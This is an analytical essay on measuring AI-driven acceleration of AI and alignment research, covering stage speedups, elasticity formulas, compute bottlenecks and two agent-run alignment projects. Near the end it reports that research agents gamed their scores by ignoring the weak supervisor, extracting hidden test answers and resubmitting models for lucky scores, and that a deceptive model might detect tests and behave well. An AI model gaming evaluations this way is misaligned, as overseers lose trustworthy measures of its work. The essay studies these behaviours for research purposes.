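The share can also rise without anyone handing over an existing task. Suppose a company has 100 units of work and Claude leads 1 of them. Staff then add 34 units of new work that Claude leads, such as dashboards and extra tests. Claude now leads 35 units out of 134, or 26%. This is an extreme case, and Anthropic's staff have surely also handed over some of their old work. Rating the same February tasks again in August would separate the effect of handing over old work from the effect of adding new work.

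Anthropic published a breakdown of computing power that distinguishes safety research from other work. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development (R&D), and about 12% of that used for the AI-driven part of that R&D. Agents may therefore be doing relatively more in safety research than elsewhere. But one week is a small sample, and computing power is a poor measure of how much a safety researcher gets done, especially if the work is conceptual.

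### Estimating time saved from transcripts

A transcript, the full record of a session with an agent, allows a more direct estimate of the time saved. METR tested this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

METR used two models to estimate the time without AI. The first summarised the agent's actions while keeping the changes to the code. The second estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful output. METR instructed it to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for repairing trivial bugs the agent had introduced. METR estimated the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message, counting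 each window once even if the person was using several agents.

The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR considers each person's factor a soft upper bound on their real uplift, partly because staff used Claude Code for things they would not otherwise have done. For one person, such work made up 3.5 of the eight pull requests covered by the estimates, and about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If that work were worthless, a factor of 4 would shrink to about 2.1.

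The judge also tended to overestimate how long tasks would take. METR compared its estimates with only 34 human ones, and most of the judge's were longer. They were typically off by a factor of 2 or 3. Staff usually specialise in the tasks they do, so they would finish sooner than a general engineer. The judge also looked at each transcript separately, so it could count work that somebody undid in the next session. When METR asked several staff to estimate their own speedup over a few days, every answer was lower than the factor calculated from the transcripts.

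Finally, the transcripts leave out work done outside Claude Code. METR gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours coding with a factor of 4 and 4 hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall factor is 2.5. The bound is "soft" because someone might gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, although METR thinks this is unlikely for its staff.

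The ten-minute windows cause another problem for measuring stages. Suppose our researcher types messages in three windows and spends another 40 minutes reading the results without typing. If the work would have taken 3 hours by hand, the method counts 30 minutes and gives a speedup of 6, but she spent 70 minutes, a speedup of 2.6. (The error can also go the other way, since a ten-second message counts as ten minutes.) Analysis involves a lot of reading, so its speedup would probably be the most inflated.

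The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR suspects its own trials may understate what AI can do because developers worked on one task at a time. However, the tasks people add when they run more agents may be less valuable.

Companies have far more transcripts than METR, and they could have the judge label each piece of work by stage. This would work best for implementation, because a judge can make a reasonable guess at how long a person needs to write a piece of code. Nobody has shown that it can guess how long a person would have taken to think of a particular hypothesis.

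### Comparing activity with progress

Anthropic said in the Mythos Preview system card that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering execution. Later cards give estimates of overall acceleration that aren't broken down by research stage. Zvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an estimate of at least 1.5x from the Opus 5.5 card, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 1.7x for the Haiku 5.5 card.

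For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks checking Anthropic's internal data. Infobae reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain.

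The company's public statements had been more cautious. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

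The rate of improvement is a useful check on activity counts because writing more code doesn't automatically raise it. However, the tests used to measure it cover tasks that are easy to verify, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The rate also measures the result of the whole research process, so it can't distinguish better ideas from faster implementation. METR may have seen evidence that separates the two, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

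The table gives a check for each indicator that takes little work. Most checks require a company to examine a small random sample of its own records closely.

| Indicator | Stage it reaches | Main bias | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tokens by research phase | Mostly implementation | Planning takes few words | Ask the users of 200 random sessions what each was for |
| Agent-workdays | None in particular | Slow agents count for more | List what a sample of agents finished |
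| Experiments per active experimenter | Implementation | Computing power grows, or runs get smaller | Count the separate questions in a sample of runs |
| Requests for technical support | Implementation | Better infrastructure also reduces them | Have an expert check a sample of agents' answers |
| Success and intervention rates | Mostly implementation | People choose suitable tasks, and corrections vary in length | Label a sample of interventions by stage and time |
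| AI's share of code, and code per engineer | Implementation | Low-value code counts in full | See how much of a sample is still in use three months later |
| Automation index | All three, mixed together | New work done by AI raises the share | Rate the same list of old tasks again |
| Time savings from transcripts | Mostly implementation | The judge is generous, and silent reading goes uncounted | Ask users for their own times the same day |
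| Rate of model improvement | The whole process | The tests favour tasks that are easy to check | Repeat the comparison on open-ended tasks |

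## Combining stage figures into an overall speedup

Once a study has a time share and a speedup for each stage, it can combine them into an overall speedup. The result also depends on how far extra work in one stage can make up for too little in another, which is harder to measure than the time shares or the stage speedups.

### When the mix of work is fixed

Suppose that a researcher working without AI spends 25% of her time on ideation, 50% on implementation and 25% on analysis. AI then gives her stage speedups of 1.2, 5 and 1.5. Work that used to take her 10, 20 and 10 days now takes 8.3, 4 and 6.7, or 19 days instead of 40, so she is 2.1 times as fast. If stage i took a share sᵢ of her time before AI and has a speedup of gᵢ, then

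U = 1 / Σ (sᵢ / gᵢ)

This is Amdahl's law again, written for any number of stages. The sum is the fraction of the original time that the work still takes, here 0.475. If implementation took no time, the sum would be 0.375, so faster implementation alone can't raise the overall speedup above about 2.7.

The number of days the researcher saves depends on 1/gᵢ, where gᵢ is the speedup at stage i, so averaging the three speedups weighted by time share gives too high a figure, 3.2. Raising one stage's speedup from 5 to 10 adds 2.5 to that average but saves her only 2 more days.

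Using AI at one stage can change how long another stage takes, so each stage's speedup should be measured on work in which the researcher had AI at every stage.

### When the mix can change

Amdahl's law assumes that she does 2.1 times as much of everything, but with implementation so much faster, she would probably shift towards running more experiments. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how far she shifts. If implementation becomes 1% faster relative to ideation, her ratio of implementation to ideation rises by about e%. At e = 0, the mix never changes. When e is below 1, the stages are complements, like left and right shoes, and when it is above 1, they are substitutes, like butter and margarine.

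To get the general formula, let xᵢ be the amount of stage i work she does, as a multiple of what she did before AI. Economists commonly write the value of the mix as

V = [Σ sᵢ xᵢ^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

which equals 1 before AI. Each stage now takes sᵢxᵢ/gᵢ of her time, and these fractions must add up to 1. She gets the most value when an extra minute is worth the same in every stage, which happens when xᵢ is proportional to gᵢᵉ. Scaling those amounts to fit her working time and putting them into V gives

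U = [Σ sᵢ gᵢ^(e−1)]^(1/(e−1))

Cunningham derives the two-task version. Setting e = 0 gives Amdahl's law. The exponent is undefined at e = 1, but as e approaches 1, the formula approaches the product of the speedups, each raised to the power of its time share. Economists call this case Cobb–Douglas.

| e | Overall speedup | Amount of implementation, compared with before AI | Time shares with AI (ideation, implementation, analysis) | Overall speedup if implementation were free |
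|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 times | 44%, 21%, 35% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 times | 35%, 34%, 31% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5 times | 25%, 50%, 25% | No limit |
| 2 | 3.2 | 7.9 times | 9%, 79%, 12% | No limit |

With today's speedups, the overall speedup is between 2.1 and 2.6 for any e from 0 to 1, and errors in the measured speedups could easily matter more than the choice of e. That choice matters far more for much better tools. If implementation took no time, she would be 2.7 times as productive at e = 0 and 5.3 times as productive at e = 0.5.

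U is her value uplift because it accounts for her rearranging her work. Her old-task uplift is the Amdahl figure of 2.1 for any value of e. At e = 0.5, her new-task uplift would be 2.6, so her value uplift of 2.3 falls between the old-task and new-task figures, as expected.

### What a slightly faster stage is worth

If a new tool makes one stage 1% faster, her overall output rises by about 1% multiplied by the share of her time that stage takes now that she uses AI. At e = 0, she gains 0.44% from faster ideation and 0.21% from faster implementation. Anyone who used her time shares from before AI would expect 0.25% and 0.5%, and would choose the implementation tool even though the ideation tool helps more.

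At e = 1 the old shares give the right answer, because her time shares haven't changed. Implementation is then still the best stage to improve, even though it is already five times faster. At e = 0.5, improving any of the three stages would help about equally.

The rule works only for small changes, because the shares shift as the tools improve. For the same reason, it matters whether a time share was measured before or after AI. In Cunningham's example, AI gives a fivefold speedup on tasks that take 10% of a person's time. If the 10% was measured before AI, output rises by 8.7% at e = 0 and by 40% at e = 2. If it was measured after AI, output rises by 40% at e = 0 and by 8.7% at e = 2.

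### Working out e from time records

A company that has time shares from before and after AI, along with the speedups, can calculate e. For any two stages i and j, with s′ for the shares after AI,

e = 1 + ln[(s′ᵢ/s′ⱼ) / (sᵢ/sⱼ)] / ln(gᵢ/gⱼ)

Suppose our researcher used to spend twice as much time on implementation as on ideation, and now spends 34.1% on implementation and 34.8% on ideation. The ratio has fallen from 2 to 0.98. Implementation has sped up 4.17 times as much as ideation, so e = 1 + ln(0.49)/ln(4.17) = 0.5.

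The estimate is sensitive to mistakes in the records. If a coder wrongly moves 5 percentage points of her time from ideation to implementation, e comes out at 0.7, and the opposite mistake gives 0.3. Overestimating the speedup causes a larger error. If she believes implementation is 5 times faster but it is really only 2.5 times faster, the same time shares imply that e is close to 0. Her overall speedup is then 1.7, not the 2.3 she would have calculated.

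The Törnqvist index, used in economics, approximates the overall speedup without requiring e. It is the exponential of a weighted sum of the logarithms of the stage speedups, where each stage's weight is the average of its time shares before and after AI. In the example it gives 2.33, compared with the exact answer of 2.32. It still requires time shares from before AI, which few research groups recorded.

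All of this assumes that the researcher divides her time sensibly and that e is the same for small and large speedups. Cunningham doubts the second assumption. For instance, she may plan her studies as before if her experiments take 20% less time, but start testing every idea she has if they run 50 times faster.

### Jones on bottlenecks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives the same formula from a research group's budget, using shares of spending instead of shares of time. He measures bottlenecks with a parameter θ, where e = 1/(1 − θ). He cites an earlier study he co-authored that estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were negative in every field, with a median of about −1, which corresponds to e = 0.5. The study relied on differences in researchers, not in their machines, so it is only indirect evidence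 about AI.

Jones also identifies θ = −1 with Amdahl's law, which is confusing because Amdahl's law is the case e = 0 in this section. The θ = −1 case matches Amdahl's law if nobody can move resources between tasks. Jones's formula lets the group move its budget to wherever it is most useful, which reduces the bottleneck. If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.5, while Jones's formula gives 2.25.

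Even infinitely good machines would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25. Many of those machines are microscopes and centrifuges, which AI doesn't replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, the factor falls to 1.44. As an informal check, Jones points out that a computer can invert in one minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the understanding of economics has not improved at anything like that rate.

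He concludes that the number of tasks AI can take over matters more than how good it gets at a few of them. With θ = −1 and infinitely capable AI, automating a quarter of the tasks that people now do would raise the rate of progress at most 4-fold, and automating 90% of them would raise it at most 225-fold. He thinks fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, could therefore speed up far more than drug development.

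The ceilings hold only for a fixed set of automated tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in its model as long as automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

### Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code

In July 2026, Kwa applied the formula in reverse, using the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge to estimate how much more research they were getting done. He assumed they used to spend half their time on code and that AI doesn't help with anything else.

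At e = 1, the answer is 8 to the power of a half, or 2.83. For other values of e, he used the relation

M = gᵉ / U^(e−1)

where M is the rise in code output and g is the speedup per hour of coding. Together with the formula for U, this determines both unknowns.

| e | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Overall speedup |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
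| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The overall speedup hardly changes because the two unknowns, the coding speedup and how well code substitutes for other work, offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, people will have spent less time coding, so only an enormous coding speedup could have produced eight times as much code, and that speedup frees up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people will have moved most of their time into coding, and a fourfold speedup is enough to produce that much code.

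This is partly luck, because the offset is almost exact when output rises about 7.4 times and gets worse further away. If output had risen thirtyfold, the overall speedup would be 3.5 at e = 0.5 and 5.5 at e = 1. The estimate is also much more sensitive to the time share than to e. At e = 1, the eightfold rise implies a speedup of 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of the day and 4.3 if it took 70%. Kwa says he is quite uncertain about the 50% time share.

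The table also gives a lower bound for e. Kwa thinks e is at least 0.5 because he finds it implausible that coding is more than 23 times faster per hour, or that Anthropic's staff now spend less than 17% of their time on it.

His second version drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally, and gives important code a much smaller speedup than low-stakes code. If each used to take half of the coding time, for instance, writing low-stakes code becomes 22.6 times faster and writing important code 2.8 times faster. The overall speedup then falls to 2.49. Other plausible splits give between 2.33 and 2.66, and his central estimate is about 2.5.

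Kwa lists three plausible ways for the true figure to be below 2:

- AI may write longer code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers' changes added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. A factor of 1.83, near the middle, would shrink the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the overall speedup to between 1.84 and 2.08.
- Much of the new code may be barely useful. The formula already allows for some of this, since it gives extra code less and less value, but people may be writing even more low-value code than it predicts.
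- People may spend too much time on coding because it has become more fun, which breaks the assumption that they divide their time sensibly.

Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much of the rise, because code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and then more than tripled in two quarters. He also points out that AI must help with some work other than coding. Even a speedup of 1.3 there would raise the overall speedup from 2.83 to 3.22.

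His METR colleague Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible too, but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is worth very little, Rush argues, the real rise is closer to 2.5 times. By Kwa's formula that is a speedup of only 1.6 at e = 1. It would also remove most of the evidence against strong bottlenecks, because a 2.5-fold rise is possible at e = 0.2 with coding just 7.5 times faster. (The overall speedup would then be about 1.9.)

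Anthropic could help settle the dispute by having engineers grade a random sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026 without knowing the year of each change, and by publishing how its staff divide their time.

### Adding computing power

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so researchers who work 2.83 times as fast don't make progress 2.83 times as fast. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

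progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same computing power, 2.83 times the labour gives 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times the progress. Doubling progress would take about 3.5 times the labour.

This is relevant to Anthropic's statement, in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of the company's progress. Kwa thinks he and Anthropic are probably estimating different quantities. That explains part of the difference, though 1.77 is not very far short of 2. The rest may be due to the exponent, which people disagree about a lot.

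| Basis for the exponent | Exponent on labour | Progress with 2.83 times the labour | Researcher uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Greenblatt's rule, as Kwa uses it | 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| Redwood's guess that 4 times the labour gives 1.75 times the progress | 0.40 | 1.52 | 5.6 |
| Salaries as a third of the cost of training models | 0.33 | 1.41 | 8 |
| Anthropic's estimate that doubling needs ten times the observed uplift | 0.19 | 1.22 | 40 |

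The second row comes from Redwood Research's response to the Mythos claims. The last row is based on the assumption that the observed uplift is the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll. If Anthropic is right about the exponent, Kwa's estimate is easily compatible with the phrase "well short of".

The third row uses a result that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply to whole companies in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If a company spends its money well, 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. This is the same rule as for time shares. The salary figure is an older estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research.

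A fixed exponent also assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and computing power. (This is a separate number from the elasticity between stages.) *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate for AI research, and as offering 0.7, for labour and capital in American manufacturing, as a comparison. A company can't turn its researchers' spare hours into chips, so with computing power fixed the formula is

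progress = [0.55 × labour^((e−1)/e) + 0.45]^(e/(e−1))

At e = 0.7, 2.83 times the labour gives 1.67 times the progress, not much less than at e = 1. But a hundred times the labour gives 4.5 times the progress, compared with 12.6 times at e = 1, and no amount of labour gives more than 6.4 times the progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One problem is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the models that companies train.

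Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but admit this is expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Suppose the first two answers are 1.3 and 1.4 times. If the third is about 1.8, their product, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is near 1. A third answer of 2 would mean the inputs are complements.

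Computing power is also growing, and Kwa says it triples every year. By Greenblatt's rule, that multiplies research output by about 1.6 each year even if AI adds nothing. Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that comes from AI. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would be about 5 times as fast overall when AI's contribution reached the threshold.

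### Whether the speedup feeds on itself

An overall speedup at one moment doesn't show whether AI progress will keep accelerating. For that, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner, even with no growth in staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

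- the return to research, meaning growth in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model of given ability) divided by growth in research effort
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gets one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks
- the number of points AI gains as algorithmic efficiency grows

They put the first at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

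For comparison, they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025, when the benefit from AI was not clearly above zero, and the release of Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They also think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Kwa's estimate of a 1.77-fold gain, which accounts for computing power, would be less than 4% per point.

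However, an average over 16 points can obscure a recent rise. If a doubling, half of that fourfold gain, had come in the last 4 points, the recent rate would be 17% per point. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

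## Using stage data to find which alignment input becomes scarce

If AI progress speeds up, alignment research has less time to keep pace, and funders and group leaders need to know which input to add next. The scarce input is the one where a small increase would add most to research progress. Hours and chips are measured in different units, so it is easiest to compare inputs by how much progress another $10,000 spent on each would produce. The main candidates are conceptual framing, people who can direct and judge experiments, capacity to review AI output, and computing power.

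### Why each might run short

Conceptual framing means turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to work on. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that this is already the main bottleneck. Before anyone can test a model for deception, for example, someone has to define deception well enough to be confident that the test measures the right thing. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months, but to make framing only about twice as fast within 18 months. His reason was that a model can offer twenty definitions, but a person still has to judge which one captures the worry. He calls the quantitative evidence on framing thin.

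In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues start from nearly the opposite complaint, that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Both complaints could be right, since a group can have many directions but few precise questions.

The case for a shortage of people who can direct and judge experiments comes mostly from hiring. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Interviewees said that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops. AI may make this worse, because senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept code that somebody later has to rewrite. Anthropic also names research judgement as a remaining human advantage,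 but suggests that it may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. (Its models did get better at picking a researcher's next step, though on moments chosen because the researcher had gone wrong.)

Review becomes scarce if agents produce work faster than people can check it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment has a more basic problem, because many of its tasks have no clear criteria for success and people judge them badly. On such tasks, training an agent on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. More hours of review would reduce a backlog but do little to catch these errors.

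Computing power could run short because agents reduce the human time each experiment takes but not the computing power it needs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) write that some alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Researchers would then run larger experiments as well as more of them.

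### What the records would show

These sources mostly don't say what their views imply for time records, but the implications are fairly clear.

| Scarce input | Time shares | Stage speedups | Queues | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual framing | Ideation grows, mostly time spent defining questions | Large for implementation, small for framing | Agents and chips sit idle for lack of a precise question | Groups look for people who can start new agendas |
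| People who direct and judge | Senior staff spend more time choosing next steps and interpreting results | Larger on projects with a senior lead than on others with the same tools | Proposals and results wait for a senior decision | Supervisor posts stay open while groups turn away good juniors |
| Review capacity | Time flagged as review grows in every stage | Large at first, then smaller once rework counts against its source | Finished work waits for a reader, or later audits find more faults | Groups recruit reviewers or build checking tools |
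| Computing power | People spend more time shrinking and rationing runs | Larger in working time than in elapsed time | Runs wait for chips | New money goes to chips before staff |

A growing share of ideation fits either of the first two rows, so a study also has to record what unfinished work is waiting for and how long each item waits, as well as how many items are waiting. If 5 results arrive each week and 10 are waiting, a new result waits about two weeks. If agents raise arrivals to 20 a week and 20 are waiting, a new result waits about one week, even though the queue is twice as long.

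A shortage of review is the hardest to detect from queue length, because a tired reviewer who approves everything in five minutes has no backlog. Chan and colleagues propose rechecking AI-generated work and recording what share turned out to be defective, broken down by how closely people had checked it. A short queue would point to scarce review if the defect rate were rising, but not if it were steady.

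Hiring is a noisy signal too. A fast-growing field will lack senior people with or without AI, and MATS Research found that headcount rules kept some large organisations from hiring even when they had room to grow. Its interviewees still strongly preferred people who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years. That would fit a future shortage of framing, but it is a forecast. When a reader asked how the 2024 edition had held up, MATS said it hadn't formally checked.

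Spending on computing power can mislead in the same way. Its share of a group's budget may rise because chips are scarce, or just because the group has replaced some staff work with agents.

### Why speedups alone cannot decide

Suppose a field has ideation specialists and implementation specialists who can't do each other's jobs. Both groups work the same number of hours, and before AI an extra hour from either was worth the same. AI then makes ideation 1.2 times faster and implementation 5 times faster. It seems obvious that ideas are now scarce, but that depends on the elasticity of substitution, e. The value formula from the previous section gives

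worth of an ideation hour / worth of an implementation hour = (1.2 / 5)^(1 − 1/e)

| e | Implementation hours that one ideation hour is worth | Share of time on ideation if people could switch |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% |

AI has both raised and lowered the value of an implementation hour. Relative to an hour of ideation, it now produces 4.2 times as much as before, but the field also has 4.2 times as much implementation for every idea, so each piece is worth less. At e = 0.5, the relative value of each piece falls by a factor of about 17, which outweighs the extra output. At e = 2, it falls only by a factor of 2, so the extra output outweighs the drop and the funder should hire another engineer.

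Africa's advice that the field should stop funding implementation capacity therefore depends on a low elasticity as well as a large speedup. The elasticity may also differ between kinds of alignment research. Africa relays an argument that brute force can partly replace intuition in machine learning, where trying something takes little effort, but less so in theoretical computer science, where it is hard to check whether an abstraction has kept what mattered. The same two speedups could then make ideas scarce in conceptual work while an engineer remained the better hire for an empirical group.

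Time records can't show the elasticity here because these specialists don't switch stages. When people can switch, changes in how they divide their hours show it, as in the last column. For these specialists, the evidence has to come from queues, from pay and vacancies, or from giving groups more of one input and measuring their output.

### Agents on weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic's April 2026 project partly tested whether many attempts can replace good ideas. Wen and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem from the 40-day example. The agents wrote code, trained small models, read each other's findings and sent predictions to a server, which returned the share of the gap recovered. The agents' best score was 97%, compared with 23% for two of the authors.

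The two authors spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers, so the 23% doesn't measure how good people are at having ideas. One of those methods was our researcher's hypothesis, to train only on the answers the weak model is confident about. An agent reached 68% with a refinement of it, training on the confident half first and then on everything at a slower rate.

People also did some of the agents' ideation by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data or using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Agents without them scored almost three times as high as the humans, which means less than 69%, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A few lines of human direction seem to have raised the score by nearly 30 percentage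 points, although this compares only one team of nine agents with another.

The directions may have helped by keeping the agents on different ideas, rather than because anyone knew which would work. Several directions that the authors had expected to fail succeeded. Wen and colleagues question whether this kind of research needs taste or just diversity, and Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. If so, the elasticity of substitution between ideation and implementation is high on this problem. Picking ideas in advance worked badly because many that sounded principled failed when the agents tried them.

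But trying every idea works only if a quick, reliable test can pick out the best one. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on coding problems that the agents hadn't worked on. The second-best recovered 75% on maths but made coding performance worse. The team also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production tools, and the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's summary describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one that had scored 78%.) The team tested only one simple version of the idea, so the result is weak evidence that the ideas can't transfer.

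The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On coding, they ran the programs to see which worked. Some recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of this, but they caught and disqualified the entries.

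Wen and colleagues still spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, so review was not yet scarce on this problem. They expect the bottleneck to move to designing evaluations whose scores agents can raise only by making real progress.

### Agents on ten alignment failures

The August 2026 project by Chen and colleagues is broader. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to reduce ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They optimised for three to five public benchmarks at once, and an automatic check rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities.

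The best method for each failure closed part of the gap to a perfect score, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten failures, that method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents never saw.

This time people contributed their own ideas. The team paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours on a proposal, and received 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. At $150 an hour, one human idea cost up to $1,200, while running five agents for two days cost about $960 in model use, not counting the chips for training.

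The comparison favours the agents, as acknowledged in the paper. Each person submitted one idea and never saw how it did, while the agents learned from about 150 scored attempts per failure. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the best method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was. With the same noise, the best of four human ideas would look only about 3 points better than it was.

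In another experiment, more relevant to ideation, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from whatever the agents chose, and the two sets did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Human directions had helped a lot in April. The later agents used a newer model and read a survey of the literature first, and either change might explain the difference.

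Every run drew on published human work, so human ideas still matter. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one technique from the literature. Without the literature review, the share of the sycophancy gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though each figure comes from a single run. The agents seem to need little help choosing among known methods for a known problem, but this doesn't show that they could have started the line of research themselves.

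In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. That looks much better than the attempt on Sonnet 4, but the agent worked directly on the larger model, and the comparison used the same kind of automated audit that the agent had been optimising for.

Review would have become scarce quickly if people had done it all. Reading 1,601 methods for half an hour each would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. AI monitors read them instead and flagged 39 for cheating, mostly for resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Bowkis and colleagues would worry that a monitor running the same model as the agents misses some of the same problems they do.

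### What a ready-made score hides

People had framed the problem before either project began. They had decided that a weak model supervising a stronger one is a useful stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI, and had invented the score. Bowkis and colleagues use this problem and score as an example of what agents might come up with only at a later stage of automation. The April project's $18,000 covers computing and model use, but not the human work of choosing the problem and making its test sets hard to game.

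Leaving that work out can reverse which stage appears to take the most human time. Suppose a team spends 30 days choosing a problem and working out how to score it, 4 days setting up agents and 2 days checking the winner. A study that starts timing once the score is ready would attribute two-thirds of human time to implementation and none to ideation. Over the whole project, ideation took 30 of 36 days, or 83%. However, the 30 days of work may serve many later projects, so a study should divide that time among all the projects that use the score.

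A score can also rise while the question behind it stays unanswered. Researchers can't safely put a dangerous model in charge of something important to see whether it misbehaves, so they use stand-ins such as honesty tests and then judge how far the results apply to the real model. Suppose that each of ten tests has a 30% chance of missing a deceptive model. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can recognise all ten as tests and behave well, that chance is at least 5%. Agents could run a thousand more tests of the same kind without bringing it below 5%. Somebody has to notice the shared weakness, and neither project's score rewards that kind of analysis.

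Chen and colleagues also point out that no benchmark exists for a failure that is new or very rare, so agents have nothing to optimise. Some of the most dangerous failures may be of this kind. The two projects are therefore decent evidence that proposing and testing methods is becoming easy on problems where progress can be scored well. They fit the view that framing and evaluation will become scarce next, although neither project measured either one.

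### The missing time records

Nobody appears to have published stage-level speedups for alignment researchers, or even records of how they spend their time. METR's unanalysed time data come from technical workers in general, and MATS reports only impressions from interviews. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI raises productivity by different amounts in safety teams and other teams.

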